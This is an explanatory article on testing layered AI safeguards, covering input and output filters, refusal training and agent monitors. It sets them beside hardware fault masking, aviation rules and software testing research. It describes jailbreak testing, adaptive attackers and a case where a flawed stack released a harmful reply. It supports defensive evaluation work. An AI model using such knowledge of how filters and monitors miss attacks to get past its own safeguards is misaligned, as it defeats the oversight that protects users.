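# Testing layered AI safeguards: each layer alone, or the whole system

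## What the layers are and how one can hide another's failure

Companies that run AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude protect them with several safeguards. Each service is built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write answers, computer code or instructions for other software. The knowledge that helps a student with a chemistry exercise can also help someone make a poison, so developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also add programs that inspect what users send and what the model sends back. Together, all the safeguards around a service form its safeguard stack, and each one is a layer.

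Developers stack safeguards because any single layer will sometimes fail, and another may catch what it missed. This redundancy also makes the stack hard to test. A tester can attack the whole stack and count what gets through, or measure each layer separately, and can reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on the method. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an early distinction between the two levels. They listed safety guardrails as a component to be evaluated separately from the complete system, and objected that most testing looked only at the model.

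### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. An input filter, usually a smaller model used only for this task, scores the request for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, which may refuse because of its training. If the main model answers, an output filter reads the answer and can withhold it, so the user sees an answer only if none of the three layers stops it.

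In real stacks the layers are less distinct, and one piece of software may filter both inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage filter against cyberattacks. A probe, a small classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the main model, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then judges that traffic, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar pair, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on biology or cybersecurity and a slower "safety reasoner" judges them. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI can also pause an answer midway while a second check runs.

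An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An action may be harmful in a way that no filter on the conversation would catch, so agents need a check on their proposed actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an "auto-review" that can deny an action, and classifiers that follow the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The classifiers run while the agent works, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, a harmful action can happen before they intervene.

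Any one layer can block an attack, so an attack succeeds only if every layer admits it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) calls this rule a unanimity veto. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through. A coincident failure occurs when two or more layers fail on the same case. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful help that succeed. It can be lower than the joint miss rate, since a prompt may pass every layer and still produce a useless answer.

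Because any layer can block a request, a single mistaken layer is enough to cause a false refusal, in which a harmless request gets no answer. Anthropic reduces this problem by sending requests that its filters flag to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one revision of the biology filter reduced the fallbacks the filter caused by about 85% in testing.

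### Four things to test

A tester who controls the stack can choose which parts to leave switched on. Four choices matter, and each answers a different question.

The helpful-only model is a version without refusal training, which developers use to measure what the model can do. Refusals distort that measurement, because a model that declines a question about laboratory work scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, and it scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline. Anthropic evaluated two versions of Claude Opus 5 on harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained version refused the tasks, which is evidence about its willingness. The evidence about ability came from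 the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running such an operation by itself.

The unfiltered model has its outside filters switched off but its own refusal training intact. Testing it shows how much would get through if refusal training were the only obstacle. OpenAI runs its main tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training, on this model and warns that the result "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Some of these tests use a fixed attack set, which does not change in response to the defence. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts in one such set, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI built the set to defeat its earlier models. Other tests use an adaptive attacker, who reads the model's replies and changes the attack accordingly. The model passes these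 tests only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

Developers do not use these terms consistently. At one point Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it also reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests and that a separate helpful-only variant exists. Mythos 5.1 with its filters off is therefore an unfiltered model rather than a helpful-only one.

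In a component test, the tester removes or bypasses every layer except the one being tested. To test a filter this way, the tester runs it on texts already labelled harmful or harmless and counts the harmful texts it misses and the harmless ones it flags. The counts show how well the filter separates the two on those texts. A jailbreak test on the unfiltered model is also a component test, because it tests only refusal training.

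An end-to-end test attacks the whole system and judges only what reaches the user or what the agent carries out. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends accessing the system as its users do, with every filter in place. This is the right set-up for finding out what an attacker of the deployed service would face, but it is a poor way to measure what the model can do. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the filters on Fable 5.1 fired so consistently that an older fallback model handled the tasks, and Fable's performance nearly matched the older model's. Anthropic therefore reported scores with safeguards off for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights.

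### One thousand prompts

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to a system with an input filter in front of a model. The filter stops 990. The model refuses nine of the remaining ten and gives harmful help on one, so the attack success rate is 0.1%. Most people would call that a pass. Judging by the log, the model also seems good, because it refused 90% of the prompts that reached it.

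Now the tester switches the filter off and sends the same 1,000 prompts to the same model. It refuses 600 and answers 400. If the model treats each prompt the same way in both runs, the full picture is this:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 591 | 399 | 990 |
| Filter passes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The end-to-end test gave the tester the full row for prompts that the filter passes, but only the total, 990, for the row above it. The tester could not learn from it how those 990 prompts divide into 591 and 399, because the model never received them.

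Even if the ten prompts were a random sample, nine refusals would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 55% to above 99%. The sample was not random, because it consisted of the ten prompts out of a thousand that the filter let through. If, for example, all ten were in a language that the filter handles badly and the main model handles well, the nine refusals would be decent evidence about requests in that language but almost none about the other 990 prompts.

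This is masking, where one layer's success hides another layer's failure from the tester. If an update had cut the model's refusal rate on these prompts from 95% to 60% the week before, the end-to-end figure could still have stayed at 0.1%. Engineers who build redundant hardware call such a defect a latent fault, meaning one that is present but has no visible effect until something else fails, which here would be the filter. Residual risk, the chance and size of harm that remain with the safeguards in place, therefore depends on more than the 0.1%.

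Singapore AISI suggests testing components when a system underperforms, to find which part needs repair. This is sensible when the fault is visible, but it gives no reason to test the individual layers of this stack, which has just scored 99.9%.

### Crediting the first layer that acts

Logging which layer stopped each prompt does not give reliable figures for the individual layers. The counts depend as much on a layer's position as on its quality, because an early refusal leaves no record of what later layers would have done. In the invented case, the log would show 990 stops by the filter and nine by the model. With the same layers, prompts and single success, reversing the order so that the filter scored only the prompts the model did not refuse would change the counts to 600 for the model and 399 for the filter.

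A real set of such counts comes from Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgment. They placed it around a small open language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used it twice. Jev first scored each prompt for harmfulness. A score of 0.9 or more meant an immediate block, and a score below 0.3 meant that the model's answer went to the user without review. For scores in between, Jev also checked the answer before release. The prompts came from two public test sets, and the outcomes were:

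| First thing that happened | 720 harmful prompts | 250 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Input blocked | 661 | 1 |
| Model refused | 12 | 3 |
| Output blocked | 7 | 6 |
| Answered | 40 | 240 |

Without filters, the model refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts, but counting only the twelve refusals would put its refusal rate below 2%. The other 181 refusals were responses to prompts among the 661 that Jev blocked at the input. They can be counted only because Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored the model's response to every prompt, including the blocked ones, and worked out afterwards what each arrangement of filters would have done. They also had Jev score all 774 responses that were not refusals, although the thresholds above required review of only 79. An ordinary log from a running service would contain neither the model's responses to blocked prompts nor scores for responses that didn't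 require review.

Dividing by the number of prompts that reached the model does not correct the figure. The model refused 12 of those 59 prompts, or 20%, compared with 27% of the full set. The filter's selection made the model look slightly worse here, presumably because prompts that get past the filter tend to be ambiguous, whereas in the invented case it made the model look better than it was. A tester therefore cannot assume in advance whether a filter will make the model look better or worse.

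The row for answered prompts also mixes two kinds of cases. Of its 40 harmful prompts, 29 led to answers that Jev reviewed and released. The other 11 had low input scores, so their answers went out without a second check and were not misses by the output filter.

"Answered" means only that a reply went out that neither Jev nor a keyword search for refusals had caught. One of the researchers read 40 randomly chosen replies by the unfiltered model to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. The keyword search also mislabelled a harmless reply about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. The counts are therefore approximate, and they describe a small model under no adaptive attack. But the gap between 12 and 193 is far too wide for such labelling mistakes to explain.

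### Two opposite errors

Masking makes the whole system look sound while parts of it are broken. This matters most when someone changes the stack or reuses a part elsewhere. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic relaxes some safeguards on Mythos for vetted customers. A low attack success rate for the Fable stack would not carry over to Mythos with those safeguards relaxed.

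The opposite mistake is to conclude that the whole system is strong because each part seems sound. In the invented case, the component tests give a miss rate of 1% for the filter and 40% for the model. Multiplying these rates predicts four successful attacks in 1,000, which would be right on average if the two layers failed independently. But the model could refuse all ten prompts that the filter misses, or answer all ten, so the same miss rates are compatible with any number of successes from zero to ten. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts that get past both layers.

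The way designers connect layers can also weaken a stack. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared their two-check stack with a simpler one, in which Jev blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more and did not check the answers. The simpler stack answered 17 of the 720 harmful prompts, and the two-check stack answered 40. In the two-check stack, they had relaxed the input gate and left doubtful prompts to the output check, which cut false refusals from 27 to 10 of the 250 harmless prompts. Jev scored one doubtful prompt, "Where can I find people to shoot?", at 0.78, high enough for the simpler stack to block it. In the two-check stack the model replied, and Jev, which at that stage received the reply without the question, scored the reply 0.01 and released it.

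## Hardware theory: why redundant systems hide their faults

Engineers who design circuits, chemical plants and aircraft studied how redundancy masks faults decades before language models had filters. They usually treat a part as either working or failed, which is simpler than how a filter or a refusal-trained model behaves. This lets them calculate how much a hidden fault reduces a system's reliability and how much of that loss a given test would recover.

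### A fault that no test can find

A very small example is a circuit with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output is

f = ab + (not a)c + bc

Two letters written together mean AND, and the plus sign means OR. The circuit is a switch whose output equals b when a is 1 and c when a is 0.

The last term, bc, never changes the settled output. It is 1 only when b and c are both 1, and then one of the other terms is also 1: ab if a is 1, or (not a)c if a is 0. Suppose a defect fixes bc permanently at 0, which engineers call a stuck-at-0 fault. To detect it from outside, a tester needs an input that sets b and c to 1, so that bc has the wrong value, and makes the other two terms 0, so that the wrong value reaches the output. No input does both, so the broken circuit passes a test of all eight input combinations.

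The online notes *Basic test concepts* work through the same circuit with different letters and explain why designers add the term, here bc. When a changes from 1 to 0 while b and c are both 1, the signal "not a" arrives slightly late because the component that inverts a needs time to respond. ab therefore drops to 0 before (not a)c rises to 1, and without bc the output briefly dips to 0. A tester can detect the missing term only by recording the output during the change, before it settles.

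In circuits without memory, a stuck-at fault is undetectable exactly when the part it affects is redundant. According to *On Redundancy and Fault Detection in Sequential Circuits*, this equivalence fails in circuits with memory. Some faults in these circuits escape conventional tests, but a tester can detect them by counting how often a signal changes.

Friedman (1967) showed in *Fault Detection in Redundant Circuits* that an undetectable fault can spoil the tests for other faults. Test designers often assume that a circuit has at most one fault, and a set of tests built on this assumption may no longer be valid if an undetectable fault is already present. Friedman saw this as a reason, besides economy, to eliminate certain kinds of redundancy.

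A circuit that outputs 1 unless its three inputs, a, b and c, all agree shows how this can happen. It can be built from six terms, each of which is 1 when one particular input is 1 and another is 0. Any disagreement among the inputs turns on exactly two terms, so if one sticks at 0, the other still keeps the output at 1. Testing the five inputs 000, 111, 011, 101 and 110 reveals every detectable single stuck-at fault. Suppose the term for "a is 1 and b is 0" sticks at 0, and later the term for "a is 1 and c is 0" does too. The input 100 now gives 0 when it should give 1, but all five tests still pass because none of them uses 100.

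Friedman added that single-fault tests can remain valid in circuits with some useful redundancy, such as terms that prevent brief glitches. The term bc is an example. The test for a dead ab sets a and b to 1 and c to 0. Those inputs make bc 0 even when it is working, so the test works even if bc is dead too.

Most masking is partial. Balasubramanian and Naayagi (2017), in *Redundant Logic Insertion and Fault Tolerance Improvement in Combinational Circuits*, measured it in a circuit whose output is 1 when at least two of its four inputs are 1. They flipped one internal signal under each of the 16 possible inputs, and the output stayed correct in seven cases. A second circuit that computes the same function masked only ten of 48 possible fault cases. Because masking makes a circuit more tolerant of faults, they proposed adding redundant logic to increase it. But a tester who tried one random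 input on the first circuit would miss the flipped signal 44% of the time, though trying all 16 would reveal it.

### Three modules and a vote

Designers of critical systems often use redundancy because it hides faults. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a module do the same job, and a component called a voter outputs the majority answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (Flad, Leyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most widely used form of redundancy, especially in high-radiation environments such as space.

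Let R be the probability that one module works throughout a mission. The system works if all three modules do, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is 3R² − 2R³, or 0.972 when R = 0.9, so using three modules instead of one cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. The calculation assumes that the modules fail independently and that the voter never fails. Flad and colleagues warn that one faulty voter can bring down the whole system unless designers add protection such as self-checking or redundant voters.

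Now suppose that one module is already dead and nobody has noticed. Both of the others must work, and the probability of that is 0.9² = 0.81. This is worse than the 0.9 of a single module with no redundancy at all. The chance of failure is 19%, almost seven times what the designer calculated. (Strictly, this assumes that the dead module always votes wrongly. A module stuck at 0 is right by luck whenever the correct answer is 0.)

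A check of the system's output before the mission would not distinguish the two situations, because two working modules outvote a dead one. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) defines a system as masking faults completely when they have no consequences that a user can observe. One of its examples is a memory that stores each bit in three cells and returns the majority value, so a read still gives the right answer if one cell loses its charge. The next write would restore that cell, but a permanently broken cell would stay broken while reads remained correct.

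Two modules and a comparator have the opposite weakness. As Flad and colleagues explain, the comparator detects a disagreement but can't identify which module is right, so something else has to correct the error. A designer can get both benefits with a three-way voter that also records each disagreement. The user then receives the majority answer, and the maintenance crew learns that a module needs attention.

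### Hidden failures and proof tests

Airline engineers call latent faults hidden failures and treat them as a separate category when they plan maintenance. The crew can't report hidden failures, and these failures raise the chance that a later one will be disastrous.

Suppose two parts back each other up, and each has a 1% chance of failing during a flight. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail on that flight is one in 10,000. If one has already failed, the chance of being left with neither is one in 100. Mechanics therefore inspect such parts on a schedule, even when nobody has reported a problem. Inspections shorten the time an aircraft relies on one part while everyone believes it has two, although they do not prevent the first failure.

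The problem is worse in a system that rarely has to act. A chemical plant may have sensors and valves that shut off a flow when the pressure gets too high, but they may not be needed for years. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides random failures in such equipment into safe and dangerous ones. A safe failure may shut the plant down for no reason, which people notice, while a dangerous failure may prevent the equipment from acting when needed. Engineers class a dangerous failure as undetected if the equipment's own diagnostics do not reveal it.

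Engineers find these failures with a proof test, in which they deliberately exercise the equipment. The test aims to expose unrevealed dangerous failures in every component of a safety function, so that engineers can repair them and return the equipment to its "as new" state (Green, 2016, *Proof Testing*). They may test components separately and at different intervals. HSE inspectors advise companies that periodic testing helps show they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

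The test needs to reach every component. Suppose a pipe has two shut-off valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. If an engineer triggers the shutdown and the flow stops, the engineer knows only that at least one valve closed. To learn whether both work, the engineer has to close each valve while holding the other open. For AI safeguards, the equivalent of triggering the shutdown is called an end-to-end test, and the equivalent of closing one valve at a time is called a component test.

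### The chance of failure when it matters

Engineers usually measure a standby system by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work at a random moment when it is needed. They calculate this for channels, which are complete paths, such as from sensor to valve, that can each carry out the safety function alone.

Suppose a channel fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and only a proof test, run every τ years, can reveal the failure. Immediately after a test and any repair, the probability that the channel has failed is zero. After a time t, it is about λt, provided λt is small. Between tests, the probability therefore rises about linearly from zero to λτ, with an average of about λτ/2.

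When either of two channels is enough, the system fails only if both are dead. The probability of this at time t is approximately (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval. Multiplying the two channels' separate averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low because engineers tested both channels on the same day, so each channel's chance of being dead peaks at the same time, shortly before the next test. Testing one channel halfway between the tests of the other lowers the average to 5(λτ)²/24, a reduction of more than a third with no extra tests.

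These formulas assume that the channels fail independently, but a flood can disable both, and so can a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers account for such common causes with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that disable both channels at once. The pair is no better than one channel against those failures, so engineers add βλτ/2 to the average.

With λτ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the figures are:

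| Contribution | Formula | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | λτ/2 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, independent failures | (λτ)²/3 | 0.00013 |
| Two channels, common causes | βλτ/2 | 0.001 |
| Two channels, total | (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 0.0011 |

(A stricter version counts only the fraction 1 − β of failures as independent, which barely changes the total.)

Common causes account for 88% of the total risk. Adding the second channel would cut the risk by a factor of 75 if the channels were independent, but with a tenth of failures in common, it cuts the risk by a factor of nine. Even at a β of 1.3%, common causes would contribute as much risk as independent failures. A third channel of the same design would help very little, because it would reduce only the risk from independent failures, which is already small.

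Making the channels less alike is more effective. The HSE recommends preventing common failures with diverse technology, physical separation, and independent utilities, maintenance and test procedures. If one technician tests both channels with the same faulty gauge, the proof test itself can become a common cause of failure.

### Testing the pair instead of the channels

The same arithmetic shows what an engineer loses by testing only the assembled system. In this example, two channels start out new and fail independently, each at a rate of 0.02 per year. Tests are perfect, repairs are immediate, and a dead channel stays dead until someone repairs it.

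If the engineer tests each channel once a year and repairs any that have failed, the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.00013, as above.

Suppose instead that the engineer tests only the pair each year, and repairs both channels if the test fails. A pair with one dead channel passes, so that channel remains dead for the following year. Let s be the chance that a year begins with exactly one dead channel. For the next year the chance is

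0.0388(1 − s) + 0.9802s

Here 0.0388 is the chance that exactly one of two working channels fails within a year, and 0.9802 is the chance that a single remaining channel works through the year. If the remaining channel also fails, the system fails the test and both channels are restored to working order.

Starting from zero, s reaches 45% by the beginning of the twentieth year, and its average over the twenty years is 26.6%. In a year that begins with one channel dead, the average probability of failure on demand is that of a single channel, 0.0099. In a year that begins with both sound, it is 0.00013. Weighting the two gives

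0.266 × 0.0099 + 0.734 × 0.00013 ≈ 0.0027

This is about 21 times the figure for testing each channel. It keeps rising after twenty years towards 0.0066, two-thirds of the risk of having only one channel, so the second channel eventually loses most of its benefit.

The engineer would see little sign of this in the test records. The pair would have an 89% chance of passing all twenty annual tests. Among pairs that passed every test, half would have one dead channel at the end.

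Common-cause failures narrow the gap between the two methods, because a fault that disables both channels shows up whether the engineer tests each channel or only the pair. With β = 0.1 and the other assumptions unchanged, testing each channel gives 0.0011 and testing only the pair gives about 0.0033, a factor of three. So the case for component tests is strongest where the layers fail independently, which is also where redundancy is most valuable. An end-to-end test is better suited to finding failures that the layers share.

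### Limits on latent failures in aircraft and cars

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its rules for large aircraft to deal with this problem. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the earlier rules let it certify an aircraft with a latent failure that would cause a catastrophe if one other failure occurred. The rules also did not require inspections for such failures, although manufacturers often arranged them. The FAA attributed some past accidents and incidents partly to inadequate design standards for latent failures.

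The rule concerns "significant" latent failures, which could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with other specific failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures as far as is practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can stay hidden. The FAA originally proposed that any significant latent failure that couldn't practically be eliminated should have a probability of no more than one in 1,000 between inspections. The avionics manufacturer Garmin objected that this limit would apply even when a catastrophe required several further failures, and the FAA moved the general limit into its guidance.

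It kept a binding limit for the most dangerous combinations, in which two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could remain hidden for more than one flight. For these the manufacturer has to show three things:

- Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
- If any one latent failure has already happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which in the FAA's guidance means about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
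- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than one in 1,000.

The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies the one-in-1,000 limit to the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time, which is the time between one moment when the part is known to work and the next. A channel that fails at 0.02 per year, like those above, would need a test about every 18 days to meet the limit. The guidance also shows how this limit combines with the requirement that a catastrophe have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. If the latent failure has a probability of one in 1,000, the second failure must occur no more than about once in a million hours. If the second failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure must have a probability of no more than one in 10,000.

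The general duty to eliminate or minimise a latent failure does not apply if the system still meets its safety targets when manufacturers set the failure's probability to 1, calculating the risk as though it had already happened. For the three-module system above, this would mean using a reliability of 0.81 instead of 0.972.

The FAA advises against relying on periodic checks where reliable continuous monitoring is practical. It also recognises that testing carries risks. If meeting the one-in-1,000 limit would require complicated maintenance between flights, mechanics might reassemble something incorrectly, so a less frequent check in a proper workshop may be safer.

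To guard against common-cause failures, the FAA treats any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer therefore has to show that two channels are independent before it can claim credit for both.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, uses a latent-fault metric. The metric excludes faults that can violate a safety goal by themselves, which a separate metric covers. It gives the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults, meaning those that neither the car's safety mechanisms nor the driver would notice. The targets for the three highest safety classes are at least 60%, 80% and 90%, in ascending order of danger. The metric describes how well a design reveals its faults, whereas the FAA's product also depends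 on how long each fault can stay hidden.

### Random wear and deliberate search

All these calculations assume that parts fail at random and that the need for them doesn't depend on which part has failed. The FAA's list of external events includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". AI safeguards, however, have to withstand people who deliberately look for gaps.

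Some failures of AI safeguards resemble a dead channel. If a faulty update switches off a filter, every prompt gets through, and the arithmetic of test intervals applies reasonably well. But a filter that is running normally also misses some prompts while blocking others, and the hardware model doesn't describe those misses. In that model, a probability of 0.00013 means that both channels are dead for about 70 minutes a year. On a day when the system works, it works every time someone tries it.

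A joint miss rate of 0.00013 on randomly chosen prompts understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying new ones. If each prompt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 10,000 prompts would have about a 73% chance of at least one success. An adaptive attacker could need far fewer prompts.

Engineers can treat a plant's beta factor as a property of the equipment and its surroundings, but in a safeguard stack the share of common failures depends partly on the attacker's skill and persistence. A beta factor that testers estimate from a fixed attack set may therefore be much too low. A repair also cannot restore a filter to "as new" in Green's sense, because attackers keep what they have learned about it.

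Masking also gives less protection in AI safeguards than in the three-term circuit, where the settled output is correct for every input. A filter isn't guaranteed to block every harmful prompt, and an attacker who finds one that passes can immediately exploit any weakness in the model.

Such a gap is more like a design mistake than a worn part, and the FAA treats design mistakes separately from failures. The FAA says exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may be impossible because engineers can't determine every state the system might enter. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned series of checks on the requirements, design and implementation. These checks must be more rigorous where a malfunction would be more severe.

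## Software theory and experiments: parts, wholes and shared mistakes

Software does not wear out, so its failures nearly always come from design mistakes. A program that gives a wrong answer to some input today would have given the same wrong answer on the day it was finished. Software engineers therefore needed a different theory from the one for hardware. They wanted to know how much they could learn about a program's parts by testing the whole, and whether programs written by different people fail on the same inputs. Filters and language models are also software, and their blind spots are present from the day they are released.

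### Adequate tests of the whole and of its parts

In software engineering, an adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough. Statement coverage, for example, requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take both outcomes of every decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every route through the program. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms that any such criterion should satisfy. Most are uncontroversial, such as the axiom that adding tests to an adequate set cannot make it inadequate. Two of them concern how testing a program's parts relates to testing the whole.

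The antidecomposition axiom holds that adequate tests of a whole need not be adequate for its parts. More exactly, there is a program P with a component Q, and a set of tests adequate for P, such that the values reaching Q during those tests are not adequate for Q. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine that only ever receives sorted data:

```
read a list that is already in order
sort the list
print the list
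```

This program would print the right list every time even if the sorting routine did nothing. A tester could therefore try every list the program will ever receive without learning whether the routine can sort. The fault would appear only if someone copied the routine into a program that receives unsorted lists. A model behind an input filter is in a similar position, because it receives only the prompts that the filter passes.

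Weyuker argued that testers should not neglect a feature just because its current users would never need it, warning that features nobody expects to use "have a way of becoming used." For example, a company might test a text formatter for secretaries and later give it to programmers.

The anticomposition axiom covers the opposite case: adequate tests of the parts need not be adequate for the whole. To show that path coverage satisfies this axiom, Weyuker used two short programs, run one after the other:

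```
if x < 11 then x = 0, else x = 1
if x = 0 then x = 0, else x = 1
```

The inputs 10 and 11 take both routes through the first line. They leave x as 0 and 1, so they also take both routes through the second line. On paper the combined program has four routes, and the tests take only two of them. The other two happen to be impossible here, so no fault could hide in them. With two inputs, a and b, an untested route can do real damage:

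```
if a = 1 then x = 0, else x = 1
if b = 1 then y = 10 / x, else y = 0
```

Two tests, one with a = 1 and b = 0 and the other with a = 0 and b = 1, take both routes through each line without errors. But when a and b are both 1, the program divides by zero. Weyuker pointed out that if testing the parts were enough, testers could stop once the smallest modules had passed and never test them together. The two-check stack that released a reply about finding people to shoot had this kind of integration fault, because the output check never received the user's question.

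Statement and branch coverage, the most common criteria, violate both axioms. The two tests above satisfy branch coverage for the combined program even though they miss the division by zero. Mutation analysis does better. The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and needs enough tests to tell every copy from the original by its output. Copies that behave exactly like the original are exempt, since no test could tell them apart. In the sorting program, a copy with a broken swapping step would be exempt, so the tests could be adequate for the whole program without ever exercising that step.

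Both axioms state only that such programs exist, not that they are common. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, also criticised a longer list of 11 such properties because several of them depended on one another. Their criticism concerns the list's use as a foundation for a theory and does not refute the examples.

### When a fault shows

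A test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) describes three steps that must occur for a fault to affect the output. The program has to run the faulty code (execution), the code has to leave a wrong value in the program's state (infection), and the wrong value has to affect the output (propagation). The method estimates the probability of each step at each place in the program.

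Suppose a shop's program calculates postage and contains a mistake in the code that converts the weights of foreign parcels. One parcel in five is foreign, so the faulty code runs 20% of the time. The mistake produces a wrong weight for one foreign parcel in ten. The program uses the weight only to choose a postage band, and a wrong weight leads to the wrong band one time in 20. The chance that a random order reveals the fault is

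0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A tester who tries 1,000 random orders has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the tester instead runs the conversion code directly on foreign parcels and checks the weights it returns, only the infection step is left to chance. The fault then shows in one test out of ten, so 29 tests give the same 95% chance.

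The same steps apply to a safeguard stack. A weakness in a model's refusal training shows up in an end-to-end test only if the input filter lets the prompt through, the model answers it, and the output filter releases the answer.

### The dispute over testability

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, informally describe testability as the probability that a program will fail under test if it contains a fault. When testability is high, successful tests are stronger evidence that the program has no faults. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a program is fault-free. If a fault would make the program fail one run in 1,000, then 1,000 successful tests raise that chance to 73%. If a fault would make it fail one run in 100, the same tests raise it to 99.996%.

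Users, however, are better off if a fault stays hidden, which is why engineers build in redundancy. Making a faulty program more testable makes it fail more often. Bertolino and Strigini concluded that when a program is so complex that it probably has faults, making it more testable may make it less trustworthy, even if it passes its tests.

An example shows when this happens. Suppose the tester is 99% sure that a program contains a fault, and the program then passes every test. The chance that it fails on its next run is:

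| How often a fault would cause failure | After 100 successful tests | After 1,000 successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00097 |
| 1 run in 100 | 0.0097 | 0.00004 |

After 100 successful tests, the more testable program is about ten times as likely to fail as the other. After 1,000, it is much safer than the other program, because a faulty version would almost never pass that many tests. But it had only about a 1% chance of passing all 1,000. If it had failed one, the test would have revealed the fault, and the developer could have tried to repair it.

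Testers can avoid much of this conflict if they can see things that users cannot. For example, a voter can record disagreements, and a component test can show testers a layer's mistakes without letting any more harmful answers reach the public.

### Two programs, one mistake

A backup computer protects against a broken computer, but not against a mistake in the program that both computers run. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight in June 1996. Its navigation unit reused software from Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and a number that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits the program allowed. The unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Before the flight, engineers had simulated the whole system with a stand-in for the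 navigation unit, so those tests could not have revealed the fault.

N-version programming is an attempt to avoid such shared mistakes. Separate people or teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the arithmetic of triple modular redundancy would apply to design mistakes as well as to worn parts. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

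Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence. The program read points from a radar plot, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out mistakes several students made. Then they ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its results was wrong.

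Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The gap was far wider for larger groups. At least three programs failed together on 704 cases, though under independence this would happen on fewer than one case in a million. On two cases, eight programs failed.

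The mistakes that programs shared turned up at both universities, so they did not come simply from students at one university picking up the same bad habits. The task included deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

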